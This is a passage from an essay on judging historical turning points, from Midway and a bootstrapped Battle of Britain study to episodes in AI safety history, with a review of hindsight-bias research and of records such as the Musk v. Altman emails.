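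Historians disagree about how easily Midway could have gone the other way. According to HistoryNet, the American dive-bombers had been searching without success and might have turned back if a squadron commander had not spotted the wake of a Japanese destroyer and guessed where it led. Bongers and Torres, in *Revisiting the Battle of Midway* (2017), simulated the battle and put Japan's chance of winning close to zero. But they calibrated their model to the actual result, and a model fitted to one lopsided victory will tend to make such victories look likely. Cox's *Battle of Midway* (2017) gives a simpler reason to doubt that the result was a miracle: the Americans had 360 aircraft, counting those based on the atoll, against Japan's 248.

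Suppose Japan had won at Midway, sinking all three American carriers and keeping its own four. According to HistoryNet's summary, Jonathan Parshall and Anthony Tully, who wrote a history of the battle from the Japanese side, think the Americans could not have attacked Guadalcanal that August. They think Japan would have taken Fiji, Samoa and other islands across the supply line to Australia, and might have invaded northern Australia. It still could not have taken Hawaii, where the main island had a garrison of at least 100,000. Japanese planners thought they would need 45,000 men, which was too few but still ten times as many as Japan had ever landed from the sea at once.

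Japan would also have fallen behind in building ships. By the middle of 1943 the United States was launching a large Essex-class carrier every two months. By that December seven of them had joined the fleet, along with nine smaller Independence-class carriers, according to the blog post *The Japanese Carrier Force in WWII (1941-1945)* (2019). Japan's new programme had by then produced two converted light carriers. A Japanese victory would have shifted the balance by six ships, the four that Japan kept and the two more that America lost. At one Essex every two months, American yards needed about a year to build six carriers, and less if we count the smaller ones. One of the two extra American losses, the *Hornet*, sank in another battle in October 1942 anyway, according to Naval History and Heritage Command's *Carrier Versus Carrier*.

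An American defeat at Midway would probably have delayed victory in the Pacific war without changing who won. The United States was already building the ships that would outnumber Japan's, and it had started many of them before it entered the war. Parshall and Tully therefore ask how anyone can call the battle decisive.

HistoryNet replies that they have chosen too narrow an outcome. In July 1942 the American Secretary of War and the Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended putting the Pacific ahead of Europe, and President Roosevelt overruled them. After a disaster at Midway, he might have accepted their advice. The war in Europe could then have lasted many months longer, perhaps long enough for Soviet troops to reach Western Europe or for the first atomic bombs to fall on Germany. The recommendation is good evidence for the first step in this sequence, but each later step needs further assumptions.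 Still, even if losing at Midway would only have delayed the end of the Pacific war, it might have changed how the war in Europe ended.

Midway's reputation also comes partly from its first historians. Dienesch traces the standard story to the American official history of 1949 and to a 1951 book co-written by Mitsuo Fuchida, a Japanese naval officer. Parshall and Tully accuse Fuchida of deliberately distorting events to blame the Japanese commander, Chuichi Nagumo. For example, Fuchida faulted Nagumo for not using a search method that the Japanese navy adopted only the following year.

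### Resampling the Battle of Britain

Counterfactuals about war seldom include numbers. *Bootstrapping the Battle of Britain* (2020), by Fagan, Horwood, the mathematician Niall MacKay and colleagues, is an exception. In the summer of 1940 the German air force tried to win control of the air over southern England, which both sides considered necessary for an invasion. It attacked shipping and the coast, then focused increasingly on airfields, and on 7 September switched to London. Many writers have called the switch a blunder.

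Bootstrapping is a statistical technique that treats what happened as a sample of what could have happened. Each day of the battle is like a card listing that day's targets and British pilot losses. A computer draws cards at random, putting each one back before drawing the next, until it has enough days for a whole campaign. Some days come up several times and others never. The computer repeats this to produce 10,000 alternative campaigns. To explore different German tactics, the researchers make some cards more likely to come up. The actual battle had 16 days of attacks mainly on airfields, 47 on coastal targets, 36 on London and 13 of reconnaissance. One alternative has 43 airfield days and no London days, so each real airfield day appears 2.7 times on average.

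The researchers measured the state of the British defence by the number of fighter pilots:

strength = pilots at the start + (0.85 × 11 × days elapsed) − pilots lost

Britain had 1,259 fighter pilots on 6 July and trained about 11 more a day. In the model, each new pilot counts as 0.85 of an experienced one, because novices were more likely to be lost in their first month. Germany invades if British strength stays below a threshold for ten days around the decision and the tides are right.

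Nobody knows where that threshold lay, so Fagan and colleagues inferred it from what a historian already believes about the real battle. A belief that Britain had a 50 per cent chance of winning implies a threshold of about 1,437 pilots. An 84 per cent chance implies 1,383, and a 97.7 per cent chance implies about 1,328. They then applied these thresholds to the alternative campaigns.

| Britain's chance of preventing invasion (%) | Historian A | Historian B | Historian C |
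|---|---|---|---|
| Battle as fought (assumed) | 50 | 84 | 97.7 |
| No switch to London | 9.1 | 31.2 | 63.7 |
| Campaign starts three weeks earlier | 0.3 | 3.8 | 18.0 |
| Earlier start and no switch to London | 0.1 | 1.0 | 8.3 |
| More attacks on airfields, none on London | 1.1 | 9.0 | 33.6 |
| Earlier start and more attacks on airfields | almost 0 | 0.01 | 0.4 |

A historian who thinks Britain was almost certain to win should therefore be much less confident that it would have won if London had never become the target. Fagan and colleagues emphasize these shifts more than any single percentage, because the percentages depend on the historian's starting belief.

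The earlier start made more difference than the switch to London, but Hitler could hardly have chosen it. German forces were still fighting in France for most of June, and they lost 1,428 aircraft in that campaign. Causal importance and contingency, as the previous section uses the terms, therefore differ in this case, because the change with the larger effect was less likely to happen.

The method assumes that the days are alike and that one day's fighting does not affect the next. It cannot include a British response to heavier attacks on the airfields, or anything that did not happen on at least one real day. Its estimates for those attacks all come from the same 16 days. The method also cannot measure the effect of more typical weather. When the researchers tried this, Britain's estimated chance rose from 50 to 58 per cent, probably because the weather had happened to differ between phases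 of the battle, and nothing in the output showed the error.

A reader quoted in Legion Magazine objected that Germany was losing aircrew and aircraft faster than Britain was. The objection has some merit, since the formula counts only British pilots. A German success in the model also means only that an invasion fleet sets out, and the fleet would still have to face the Royal Navy.

### How much of this carries over to AI safety

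Each navy at Midway wanted to sink the other's ships, so one side's loss was the other's gain. AI safety has no such sides. The founders of OpenAI and DeepMind all said they wanted safe AI. RLHF made models better at doing what users ask, which is progress in alignment, but it also made them more useful products, which brought in money for capabilities. Historians who call an event a "defeat" for AI safety are therefore assuming an answer to the hardest question, whether its effects were good or bad on balance.

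Some episodes do have opposing sides, especially in politics. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models and made them liable for some catastrophic harms. Most large AI companies opposed it, many AI safety groups supported it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. The supporters lost, but they kept their staff and their allies in the legislature. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. The veto looks more like Cannae, a defeat from which Rome recovered, than Königgrätz, which decided the war between Prussia and Austria, although SB 53 is weaker than the bill Newsom vetoed.

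Battles also have clear boundaries. Midway lasted three days, and a historian can say which ships were there. OpenAI's founding has an announcement date, but its money arrived over several years, and the book *Superintelligence* influenced people whenever they read it. The lack of clear boundaries also rules out anything like the Battle of Britain study, whose method needs many similar and independent events. The important grants, books and company launches in AI safety were few and dissimilar, and often caused one another. A historian of AI safety could still follow Fagan and colleagues by first stating how likely the actual outcome seemed, then estimating how much some change would have altered that likelihood.

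The York researchers could treat the launch of an invasion as a yes-or-no result, even if historians disagree about how close it came to happening. People in AI safety do not agree on what would count as winning, and one outcome they care about can improve while another gets worse. They can agree more easily on smaller matters, such as whether a bill became law or who runs a company.

Losses in AI safety are usually easier to recover from than the loss of aircraft carriers. Researchers who leave one organisation can join another, published ideas survive the closure of the institute that produced them, and if one donor declines to fund a project, another may step in. But this part of the analogy holds better where one actor controls something scarce. In 2017, few donors other than Open Philanthropy could have paid for a large AI safety research programme. Similarly, the Dutch company ASML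 is the only supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips, so when the Dutch government declined in 2019 to renew a licence to export one to China, the customer could not buy one elsewhere.

The conflict over Altman's dismissal in November 2023 comes closest to a decisive battle. It lasted five days, and the two sides wanted opposite things. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and the board could not have replaced them. The board gave in, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss Altman lost their seats. On the question of who would run OpenAI, the episode meets every condition that made Königgrätz decisive. Like the Battle of Britain, it may have mattered because it left the existing order in place. Whether it also decided anything about the safety of AI depends on what the board would have done if it had won, which is unknown.

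We can judge Midway's importance partly because we know how the war ended in 1945. Someone writing in May 1942, after six months of Japanese victories, might reasonably have named Pearl Harbor as the decisive battle. We don't yet know how AI safety will turn out, or which present trend will matter as American shipbuilding did in the war. Nolan's preference for attrition as an explanation does not solve this problem, because a historian still needs to know who was wearing down whom and who lasted longer.

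The historian Yuval Noah Harari, writing in the *Journal of World History* (vol. 18, no. 3, 2007), sees some merit in treating battles as events that changed the course of history, and less in treating them as symbols of long-term developments. Writers often use ChatGPT's release as a symbol of ten years of progress in deep learning, and then credit the release with the effects of that progress.

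### DeepSeek's "Sputnik moment"

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that worked through problems step by step and performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several tests. Anyone could download it, and DeepSeek had reported an unusually low training cost for the model R1 was built on. Six days later the American investor Marc Andreessen wrote on X that R1 was "AI's Sputnik moment".

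The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. It destroyed nothing, so if it was decisive, that was because of how Americans reacted. Within a year the United States had created the research agency ARPA and the space agency NASA, and had passed a law that put federal money into science education. Calling R1 a Sputnik moment is therefore partly a prediction that the shock will make the United States do something large that it would not otherwise do.

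Investors at first drew nearly the opposite conclusion. On 27 January the chip maker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any company until then, because cheaper training seemed to mean that AI companies would buy fewer chips. That prediction was wrong. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend a combined total of more than $300 billion in 2025, largely on data centres, and raised their plans during the year. By July Nvidia was worth $4 trillion.

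Much of the spending was already planned, just as the carriers that outnumbered Japan's were already on order, though it might look like the American mobilisation that Andreessen's phrase implied. Microsoft announced on 3 January that it would spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in its financial year. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to invest up to $500 billion, on 21 January, one day after R1 came out and surely after months of negotiation. Meta gave a figure of $60 billion to $65 billion on 24 January, before the market panic.

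Government policy shows a similar pattern. President Trump called DeepSeek a wake-up call, but he had already revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI on the day R1 was released and ordered a new national AI plan three days later. The plan appeared in July 2025. Congress created no agency comparable to NASA. Dario Amodei, the head of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, doubted that DeepSeek was much of a shock. In a January 2025 essay, he argued that its costs were roughly in line with the existing trend of falling prices. He had a commercial interest in saying so, just as Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies, had an interest in treating the matter as urgent.

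R1 is more likely to have changed how companies release their models. On 31 January Altman wrote in a public question session that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open models. That August the company released two language models for anyone to download, its first since GPT-2 in 2019. Altman's remark came within two weeks of R1 and in answer to a question about openness, so DeepSeek's influence is plausible. But Meta had been giving away capable models since 2023, and OpenAI might have followed later even without R1.

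## Experiments on hindsight and causal judgement

Anyone who says that R1 changed OpenAI's release policy, or that OpenAI's founding started a race, must judge how likely the result was beforehand while already knowing it happened. Since the early 1970s, psychologists have studied how knowing a result changes people's judgements. Most of their participants were students, but some were doctors or experts on world politics. None of the experiments tested people who write the history of AI safety. We can use the experiments to decide which errors to look for in that history, but not to determine whether a particular historian has made them.

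### A war with four endings

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave students a passage of about 150 words, adapted from a history book, about the war that the British governor-general of India began in 1814 against the Gurkhas of Nepal, who had been raiding the northern frontier of Bengal. Some details favoured the British, who faced only about 12,000 Gurkhas, while others favoured the Gurkhas, who were brave fighters on ground that suited their raids. The passage stopped before the end of the war.

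*Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a 1975 paper that a medical journal reprinted in 2003, describes an experiment in which Fischhoff randomly divided 100 English-speaking students in Jerusalem into five groups. One group read only the passage. Each of the other four also read a final sentence that presented a different ending as true. The British won, so three of these groups read a false ending. All the students then estimated how probable each of the four endings had been, given the passage.

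| Ending | Average estimate by students who read no ending (%) | Average estimate by students who read that this ending happened (%) |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8 | 57.2 |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3 | 38.4 |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3 | 48.0 |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3 | 27.0 |

Fischhoff repeated the experiment with other students and three other events, a near-riot in Atlanta and two cases from psychotherapy. This gave him 24 comparisons like the four in the table. In all 24, the estimate was higher when students believed the outcome had happened. The average rise was 10.8 percentage points and the largest was the 23.4 points for a British victory, so the table shows a stronger effect than usual. Reading that an outcome had happened roughly doubled its estimated odds, and the increase was greater for outcomes that had seemed less likely.

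Fischhoff called this tendency to see known outcomes as relatively inevitable "creeping determinism". He meant to contrast it with philosophical determinism, the conscious belief that whatever happens has to happen. Only 2.1 per cent of the students who read an ending gave it a probability of 100 per cent. The rest still thought that things could have gone differently, but they considered this less likely.

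The ending also changed which facts seemed important. Students in another group rated the relevance of each sentence of the passage on a seven-point scale. One sentence said that British officers learned caution "only after sharp reverses". It scored 5.78 among students who had read of a British victory, 4.11 among those who had read of a Gurkha victory, and 4.28 among those who had read no ending. Fischhoff quotes Richard Tawney, the historian who recognised a turning point in 1921, complaining that historians keep "dragging into prominence the forces which have triumphed". Readers of OpenAI's founding announcement face the same difficulty. The absence of the word "safely" from one version may look like an early warning today, but a reader in December 2015 could have taken it for an editing slip.

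The students may not have made a mistake, because an outcome is evidence about how likely it was. Fischhoff imagines a judge who has seen four wars just like this one, two of which the Gurkhas won. If the Gurkhas then win the fifth war, the judge should put their chances above 50 per cent. But there was only one war in Nepal, so nobody can say what the correct probability was.

Fischhoff's next two experiments avoided this problem by asking questions that had a right answer. He gave 80 students an ending and told them to answer as they would have without knowing it. If they could do this, their answers would match those of students who had not known the ending. Their estimates for the reported endings were still 9.2 points too high on average, hardly better than the original 10.8. The war in Nepal was an exception this time, since two of its four endings received slightly lower estimates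 than before. The only explanation Fischhoff could think of was sampling error.

In the last experiment, 94 students guessed how other students, who did not know the ending, had answered. Those who had read an ending themselves guessed 8.7 points higher for it than those who had not. The task is close to what a historian does when reconstructing what people expected at the time.

Creeping determinism can make an event look either more or less like a turning point. The charitable funder's choice raised the probability of an outcome from 0.3 to 0.8. If hindsight doubles the odds both before and after the choice, these probabilities become about 0.46 and 0.89, and the increase shrinks from 50 percentage points to 43. In practice, people may misjudge only one of the two probabilities. Someone who thinks a race became inevitable once OpenAI existed may be overestimating the probability of a race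 after the founding, which exaggerates the founding's importance. If they think a race was bound to come after the deep learning breakthroughs of 2012, they may instead be overestimating its probability before the founding, which makes the founding look unimportant.

### Misremembered forecasts

People also misremember their own predictions. In February 1972, shortly before President Nixon visited China, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked Israeli students to estimate the probability of 15 possible outcomes, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Students also estimated probabilities for outcomes of his visit to the Soviet Union that May. Nobody told them they would later have to recall their answers.

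Fischhoff and Beyth (1974) report in *I Knew It Would Happen* that about three quarters of the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had actually given to events they believed had happened. The share was 67 per cent after two weeks and 84 per cent after three to six months, but the difference narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. For events that students believed had not happened, only 57 per cent tended to remember giving lower probabilities than they had, which could easily be chance.

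The errors could be large. Fischhoff and Beyth fitted a line to the typical memory for each original estimate, using only events that students believed had happened:

remembered probability = 54 + (0.37 × original probability)

On this line, a student who had first given an event a 20 per cent chance later remembered giving it about 61 per cent. The low end of the line is probably the least reliable, because few of the events that students thought very unlikely took place. Even so, a person's memory of having always expected an AI race is weak evidence unless they wrote the expectation down.

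*Hindsight Bias*, a research review by Roese and Vohs (2012), distinguishes three beliefs that could otherwise be confused in the Nixon study and Fischhoff's earlier work. A person may misremember a prediction ("I said it would happen"), think the outcome was inevitable ("It had to happen"), or think they personally could have foreseen it ("I knew it would happen"). A person can hold one of these beliefs without the others. People who felt in control of something that went badly often claim that nobody could have seen it coming, which spares them blame, while bystanders tend to say it was foreseeable. Israelis who had supported Benjamin Netanyahu showed more hindsight bias about his 1999 election defeat than his opponents did. By analogy, we might expect OpenAI's early staff to describe its later course as less foreseeable than its outside critics do, even if both groups are sincere.

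Roese and Vohs also explain when hindsight is useful. A doctor who sees a tumour on a new X-ray should use that image to treat the patient, but it would be unfair to use the image to show that another doctor should have spotted the tumour on an earlier X-ray that looked normal. Donors can likewise learn from what followed Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI, but judging whether the grant was reasonable requires knowing what Open Philanthropy's staff could have known at the time.

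### How large the effect is

Hindsight bias is real but modest on average. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17 between knowing an outcome and giving it a higher probability. They estimated that the bias would change the decisions of at most 7 to 27 per cent of people, depending on the task and the kind of outcome, and that it might change nobody's.

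*A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. If answers follow a bell curve, about 65 per cent of people who know an outcome would rate it as more likely than the average person who doesn't know it would. The earlier correlation is equivalent to about 0.35 standard deviations, so the two analyses found effects of nearly the same size.

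Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated his second experiment with 890 people and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists that success along with two failures from 2024 and 2025. The failures do not outweigh the other evidence, but they are a reason not to assume the bias will always appear.

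Two findings from Guilbault and colleagues suggest that the average effect is too high for histories of AI safety, which deal with real events that the writers care about a great deal. Effects were larger for almanac questions, such as the distance between two cities, than for real events, and larger for neutral outcomes than for good or bad ones.

However, Roese and Vohs report that hindsight bias grows when events fit into a good story, and that surprising outcomes can increase it once people have found a convincing explanation. ChatGPT's success surprised many people, and the long progress of deep learning now seems to explain it. Expertise does not reliably reduce the bias. The 1991 analysis linked expertise to a smaller bias, but the 2004 analysis, which defined expertise more strictly, found no connection.

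Subtracting ten points from every historian's estimate would therefore be a mistake. The direction of the error is safer to apply to historians than its size, and so is the finding that people remain biased when they honestly try to ignore what they know.

### Choosing one cause among many

Hindsight bias concerns how likely an outcome seemed. A historian looking for a turning point also has to pick one cause from many, and people have other habits of judgement when they do this. Roese and Vohs cite the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that people accept that the future has many interacting causes and many possible results, but when they look back, they start from the one result that happened and tend to oversimplify what led to it.

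The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller studied which parts of the past people find easiest to imagine differently. In their 1986 article "Norm Theory", they argued that people judge an event against the alternatives it brings to mind, and that these alternatives are usually more normal than the event itself. In one of their examples, Mr Jones almost never picks up hitchhikers and Mr Smith often does. Each gives a man a lift and is robbed. 88 per cent of those asked said Mr Jones would feel more regret. Both men suffered the same loss, but it is easier to imagine Mr Jones driving past because he usually does.

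In an earlier experiment by Kahneman and Amos Tversky, participants read about a man who died in a car crash on his way home from work. In one version he had taken an unusual route, and in another he had left at an unusual time. Participants then finished a sentence that began "If only". They were much more likely to imagine a different route when the route had been unusual, and a different departure time when the time had been unusual.

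When people imagine how an event could have gone differently, they also tend to change deliberate acts. In 1991 Vittorio Girotto and two colleagues told participants about a man who was delayed several times and got home too late to save his wife. Most participants changed his decision to stop at a bar rather than the obstacles on the road. Roese and Vohs add that people's first explanation is usually somebody's intentional act, and that mechanical causes and market forces come to mind less readily.

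Founders, books and product launches have both of these features. OpenAI's founding was an unusual decision by a few well-known people, and it is easy to imagine them deciding against it. *Superintelligence* has one author and a publication date. By contrast, the computing power used to train the largest models grew several times over each year for most of the 2010s. No single decision produced this growth, and it came to seem normal because it continued year after year. Few people imagine what would have happened if chips had stopped improving in 2014, although the same founders could not have built ChatGPT with the computers of 2012. The same is true of slow growth in funding, which depends on many separate gifts.

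It is often sensible to prefer unusual causes. Investigators blame a fire on a dropped match and ignore the oxygen in the room, because oxygen is also present in rooms that don't burn. But computing power, unlike the oxygen in those rooms, increased enormously between OpenAI's founding and ChatGPT, so it could explain a change over those years. A historian who leaves it out because it grew steadily is treating it as if it had stayed constant.

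An event that is easy to imagine going differently may have been contingent, but that doesn't show it was causally important. Most of this research used short stories about individuals, and some of it measured regret, so applying it to the history of an entire field is an inference. Still, it gives a reason to be suspicious of a list of turning points when every event on it is a choice made by a named person or organisation.

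### Experts, historical laws and near misses

Experts often have a theory to defend, unlike students reading about an obscure war. In *Close-call counterfactuals and belief-system defenses*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock (1998) asked professional observers of world politics about close calls, moments when a small change might have sent history in another direction. They rejected close calls that threatened their preferred explanation of the past. Tetlock called this the "I-was-not-almost-wrong" defence. They more readily accepted close calls that rescued a failed forecast. Someone who had predicted in 1988 that the Soviet Communist Party would stay in power, for example, could point to the attempted coup of August 1991 and say that the prediction had almost come true. Both tendencies were stronger among experts with a high need for closure, a preference for simple and settled explanations.

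Tetlock and the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow then studied experts who believed in historical laws. One such law is that states always join forces against a country that threatens to dominate them. Another is that nuclear weapons keep the peace because leaders fear retaliation. In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (2001), they found that experts strongly committed to a law were more likely to reject close calls that it seemed to rule out. A firm believer in deterrence, for instance, would resist the idea that the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 nearly ended in nuclear war.

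An expert can dispute a claim that a small change could easily have altered history by arguing that the change was not possible, that it would not have had the proposed effect, or that history would soon have returned to its old course. Documents can often settle the first point. The other two depend much more on theory, so two experts can agree on every fact about the event and still disagree about how close history came to going differently.

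People who write about AI have laws of their own, such as that commercial competition makes a race inevitable. Someone who believes this will probably reject the suggestion that DeepMind could have remained the sole leader, and may be right to. Tetlock's studies do not show that rejecting a close call is a mistake, because a good theory should rule some things out. But if someone rejects every close call that challenges their theory and accepts every one that excuses a failed prediction, their judgements probably depend more on the theory than on the evidence.

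Tetlock and Lebow also tested whether experts' creeping determinism could be reduced. They asked experts to estimate how likely a peaceful end to the missile crisis, and the more violent alternatives, had been on each day. One group considered the violent alternatives as a single category. Another broke them into kinds, such as fighting within or beyond the Caribbean, and conventional or nuclear war. The second group thought the alternatives more likely, but its probabilities for peace and for the alternatives added up to more than one. Since the crisis could end in only one way, at least some of those probabilities had to be too high.

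The same thing happens with simpler questions. In a 1994 paper, Tversky and Derek Koehler asked students how likely it was that a randomly chosen death had a natural cause. The average answer was 58 per cent. Other students estimated heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their averages added up to 73 per cent. A detailed description reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked, but it also makes each possibility easier to picture and therefore easier to believe.

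Suppose a historian gives a 70 per cent chance that AI companies would have been racing by 2023, judging from the situation at the end of 2014. She then considers three alternatives, giving 25 per cent to DeepMind keeping a long lead, 25 per cent to a race that started only after 2023, and 10 per cent to governments stepping in. If these cases do not overlap, the total is 130 per cent. Dividing each estimate by 1.3 would reduce the chance of a race to 54 per cent, but this assumes she inflated all four in the same proportion. Hindsight may have inflated the first estimate much more than the others, or imagining the alternatives may have inflated those more.

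Knowing the outcome therefore makes the actual course of events look too likely, while vividly imagining alternatives inflates their apparent likelihood. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out. Tetlock and Lebow found that experts who put more effort into exploring alternatives were more likely to believe too many of them. Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reported that flexible thinkers, who were generally the better forecasters, were also more prone to this error.

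Long counterfactual stories, such as the one in which an American defeat at Midway leads to Soviet troops in Western Europe, need particular care. If a story has three steps and each has a 50 per cent chance given the one before, the whole sequence has a 12.5 per cent chance. Added details make the story more convincing even though they make it less likely to be true.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

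Fischhoff's second experiment showed that telling people to ignore the outcome does very little to reduce hindsight bias. Roese and Vohs recommend asking people to consider the opposite by explaining how an outcome that did not happen could have happened. In one study, doctors read about a patient's symptoms and then learned the correct diagnosis. Those who had to give a reason why each competing diagnosis might have been right showed less hindsight bias than those who did not, though the bias did not disappear.

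Asking people to list too many ways things could have turned out differently can backfire. Several experimenters asked for either two or ten. Listing two was easy and reduced hindsight bias, but people struggled to list ten and took the difficulty as a sign that the actual outcome had been likely all along. Roese and Vohs advise stopping at two or three.

They describe considering the opposite as consistently effective, whereas Guilbault and colleagues found that hindsight bias was no smaller in studies that tried to reduce it. The disagreement may be less serious than it looks, because the meta-analysis pooled all the attempted remedies, and a method that works could be hidden among several that don't. It also compared different studies, which may have differed in other ways. Considering the opposite has helped in some experiments, but the evidence is too mixed to rely on it to remove the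 bias.

A newer experiment suggests that people do better when they give two separate answers. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, participants who knew an outcome first estimated its probability with hindsight, averaging about 59 per cent, and then from the viewpoint of someone who did not know it, averaging 49 per cent. That drop is about as large as the usual bias. Participants may have lowered their answers because being asked twice implied that the answers should differ, and not because they had recovered an earlier state of mind. Still, the method takes little effort. A historian can write down how likely the AI race looks now and how likely it would have looked in 2015, and then defend the difference.

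None of these methods deals with inflated alternatives, and considering the opposite could make that problem worse. Tetlock and Lebow suggest asking the question both ways, first how likely the actual outcome was and then how likely the alternatives were, and revising the answers until they are consistent. In the example of the AI race, the historian would have to remove 30 points from her four estimates. This exposes a contradiction she might otherwise miss, but probabilities that add up to one can still be wrong. To find out what people expected in 2015, she needs something they wrote that year.

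## Letters, forecasts and other records made at the time

In February 2016, two months after OpenAI's launch, its research director Ilya Sutskever explained to Elon Musk why nobody could build human-level AI yet. He wrote that the field lacked key ideas and that large clusters of computers would help less than talented people. He added that AI was "doing pretty badly with language right now". In 2022 OpenAI became famous for ChatGPT, whose language model it had trained on a huge cluster. Sutskever's email is good evidence that the founders had not planned something similar from the start, though it is easy to assume in hindsight that they had.

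The email appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection that an online reader compiled from court documents and two of OpenAI's blog posts. Sutskever may have been wrong, or careful about what he told a donor, but he could not have fitted his words to a result six years away, as someone interviewed today could. Records made at the time are most useful for numerical forecasts. In the same exchange, Musk guessed that DeepMind's chance of creating what he called "a deep mind" would probably pass 10 per cent within two or three years, though perhaps not 50 per cent. If asked now what he had expected, he might well give a different figure, like the students who misremembered their forecasts about Nixon's travels.

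Letters and messages sometimes describe events from years earlier, and those parts are recollections rather than records made at the time. *Musk vs. Altman* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that in February 2023 Altman texted Musk that he didn't think OpenAI would have happened without him. Altman was also complaining about Musk's public attacks on the company, so he had a reason to be generous. That same month he wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had been "critical in the decision to start openai". The two statements are compatible, since OpenAI may have needed both men. But Altman made them about seven years after the founding, and hindsight could have affected either one.

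### How records from the time can mislead

People choose their words for their readers. On 8 December 2015, three days before OpenAI launched, Musk sent Altman a draft opening for the announcement and told him that the whole point of the announcement was to attract top talent. Historians can quote it as evidence of what the founders wanted, but it was also written to recruit people.

Private emails sometimes correct the public version. In January 2016 Sutskever told Musk, Altman and Greg Brockman, another founder, that it would be "totally OK to not share the science" once AI came closer. He thought sharing everything was right for now, at least for recruitment. Musk replied "Yup". Brockman drafted a similar answer for a fact-checker at *Wired* that March, so the founders did not intend to keep this view entirely private.

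The drafts also help explain why only one of the founding text's two versions contains the word "safely". Neither Musk's draft nor the revision Altman sent back an hour later contains it, so somebody probably added it in the last three days, although an earlier draft by Brockman may have had it. This makes it less likely that the version without "safely" resulted from the founders quietly dropping a stronger commitment.

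Records also survive selectively. The founders settled some matters by phone, and the collection contains no emails from between 24 June and 20 November 2015, the months in which a proposal became an organisation. Redactions hide some names and passages. An even larger gap is the missing records of people whose plans failed. Others may have proposed a non-profit AI laboratory in 2015, but nobody has had much reason to publish their emails, so the founders' correspondence is a poor guide to how unusual their idea was.

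In a lawsuit, lawyers choose which of the surviving records to use. Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, alleging that it had abandoned its founding promises, and the company responded by publishing some of his old emails. In one that Fortune (2024) quoted, Musk wrote that the work needed "billions per year immediately or forget it", which helped OpenAI argue that he had supported raising large sums. Being selected doesn't make the email less genuine, but OpenAI had no reason to publish any that hurt its case.

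The trial in spring 2026 brought out many more documents. *Pretrial Order No 1 in Musk v. Altman* (2026) required the lawyers to make every admitted exhibit public by three o'clock each day. Historians rarely get such quick access to a company's private papers. But the two sides were arguing about money, control and charitable promises, and had little need for documents about where the founders' fear of AI came from. The judge also excluded some evidence for legal reasons. She would not let OpenAI's witnesses testify that a prominent law firm had independently investigated one disputed event, because that would have required a smaller trial about the investigation.

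The verdict did not settle the history either. After two weeks of testimony, Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) identified no document that decided the case and suggested that the outcome depended on whether the jury trusted Musk or Altman. The jury did not have to choose between them, because it found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims on that ground (CBS News, *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*).

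### How well contemporaries judge importance

Even complete and honest records might be a poor guide to which events will matter, as Danto argued with his imaginary chronicler. In 2019 Joseph Risi, Amit Sharma and three colleagues tested this argument in "Predicting history", using 1,952,029 cables that the US State Department and its embassies exchanged between 1973 and 1979. They treated each cable as a stand-in for an event.

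To measure how important a cable seemed at the time, the researchers gave it a score based on 22 features of its labelling, such as its secrecy classification and whether it required the attention of the president or the secretary of state. To measure how important it seemed later, they checked whether the State Department's historians had included it in *Foreign Relations of the United States*, the official documentary record compiled decades afterwards. The historians had chosen 1,723 of the cables, or about one in 1,100.

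The score worked well on an easy task, in which the researchers mixed the chosen cables with an equal number of others. In that mix, a cable with a very high score was almost certain to be a chosen one. In the full collection, however, the highest-scoring cables were only about four percentage points more likely to be in the official record than the lowest-scoring ones.

The researchers also built a computer model to stand in for Danto's chronicler. They trained it on the text and labels of cables from 1973 to 1978 to recognize the kinds the historians had chosen, then used it to pick out cables from 1979. The historians had chosen 168 of that year's 321,654 cables.

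| Result for 1979 | Labels from the time | Computer model |
|---|---|---|
| Cables picked as historic | 770 | 200 |
| Picks that the historians also chose | 17 | 27 |
| Share of picks that were right | 2.2% | 13.5% |
| Chosen cables missed | 151 | 141 |

A cable picked at random had about a one in 1,900 chance of being in the official record. The labels did around 40 times better than chance but were still wrong 98 per cent of the time. The model's wrong picks look less serious on a closer reading, because 83 of the 173 dealt with the same subjects as its right ones. But it also missed most of what the historians chose. It gave one of its lowest scores to an unclassified, administrative-looking cable about a policy that kept gay people out of the department's jobs. Scholars now see that cable as part of an important moment in the history of gay rights.

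These percentages do not apply directly to AI safety. Two historians, rather than the diplomats, decided how much each label should count, and a cable can be secret without being important. The official historians were documenting foreign policy rather than looking for turning points, and they did not need to include every cable about the same negotiation.

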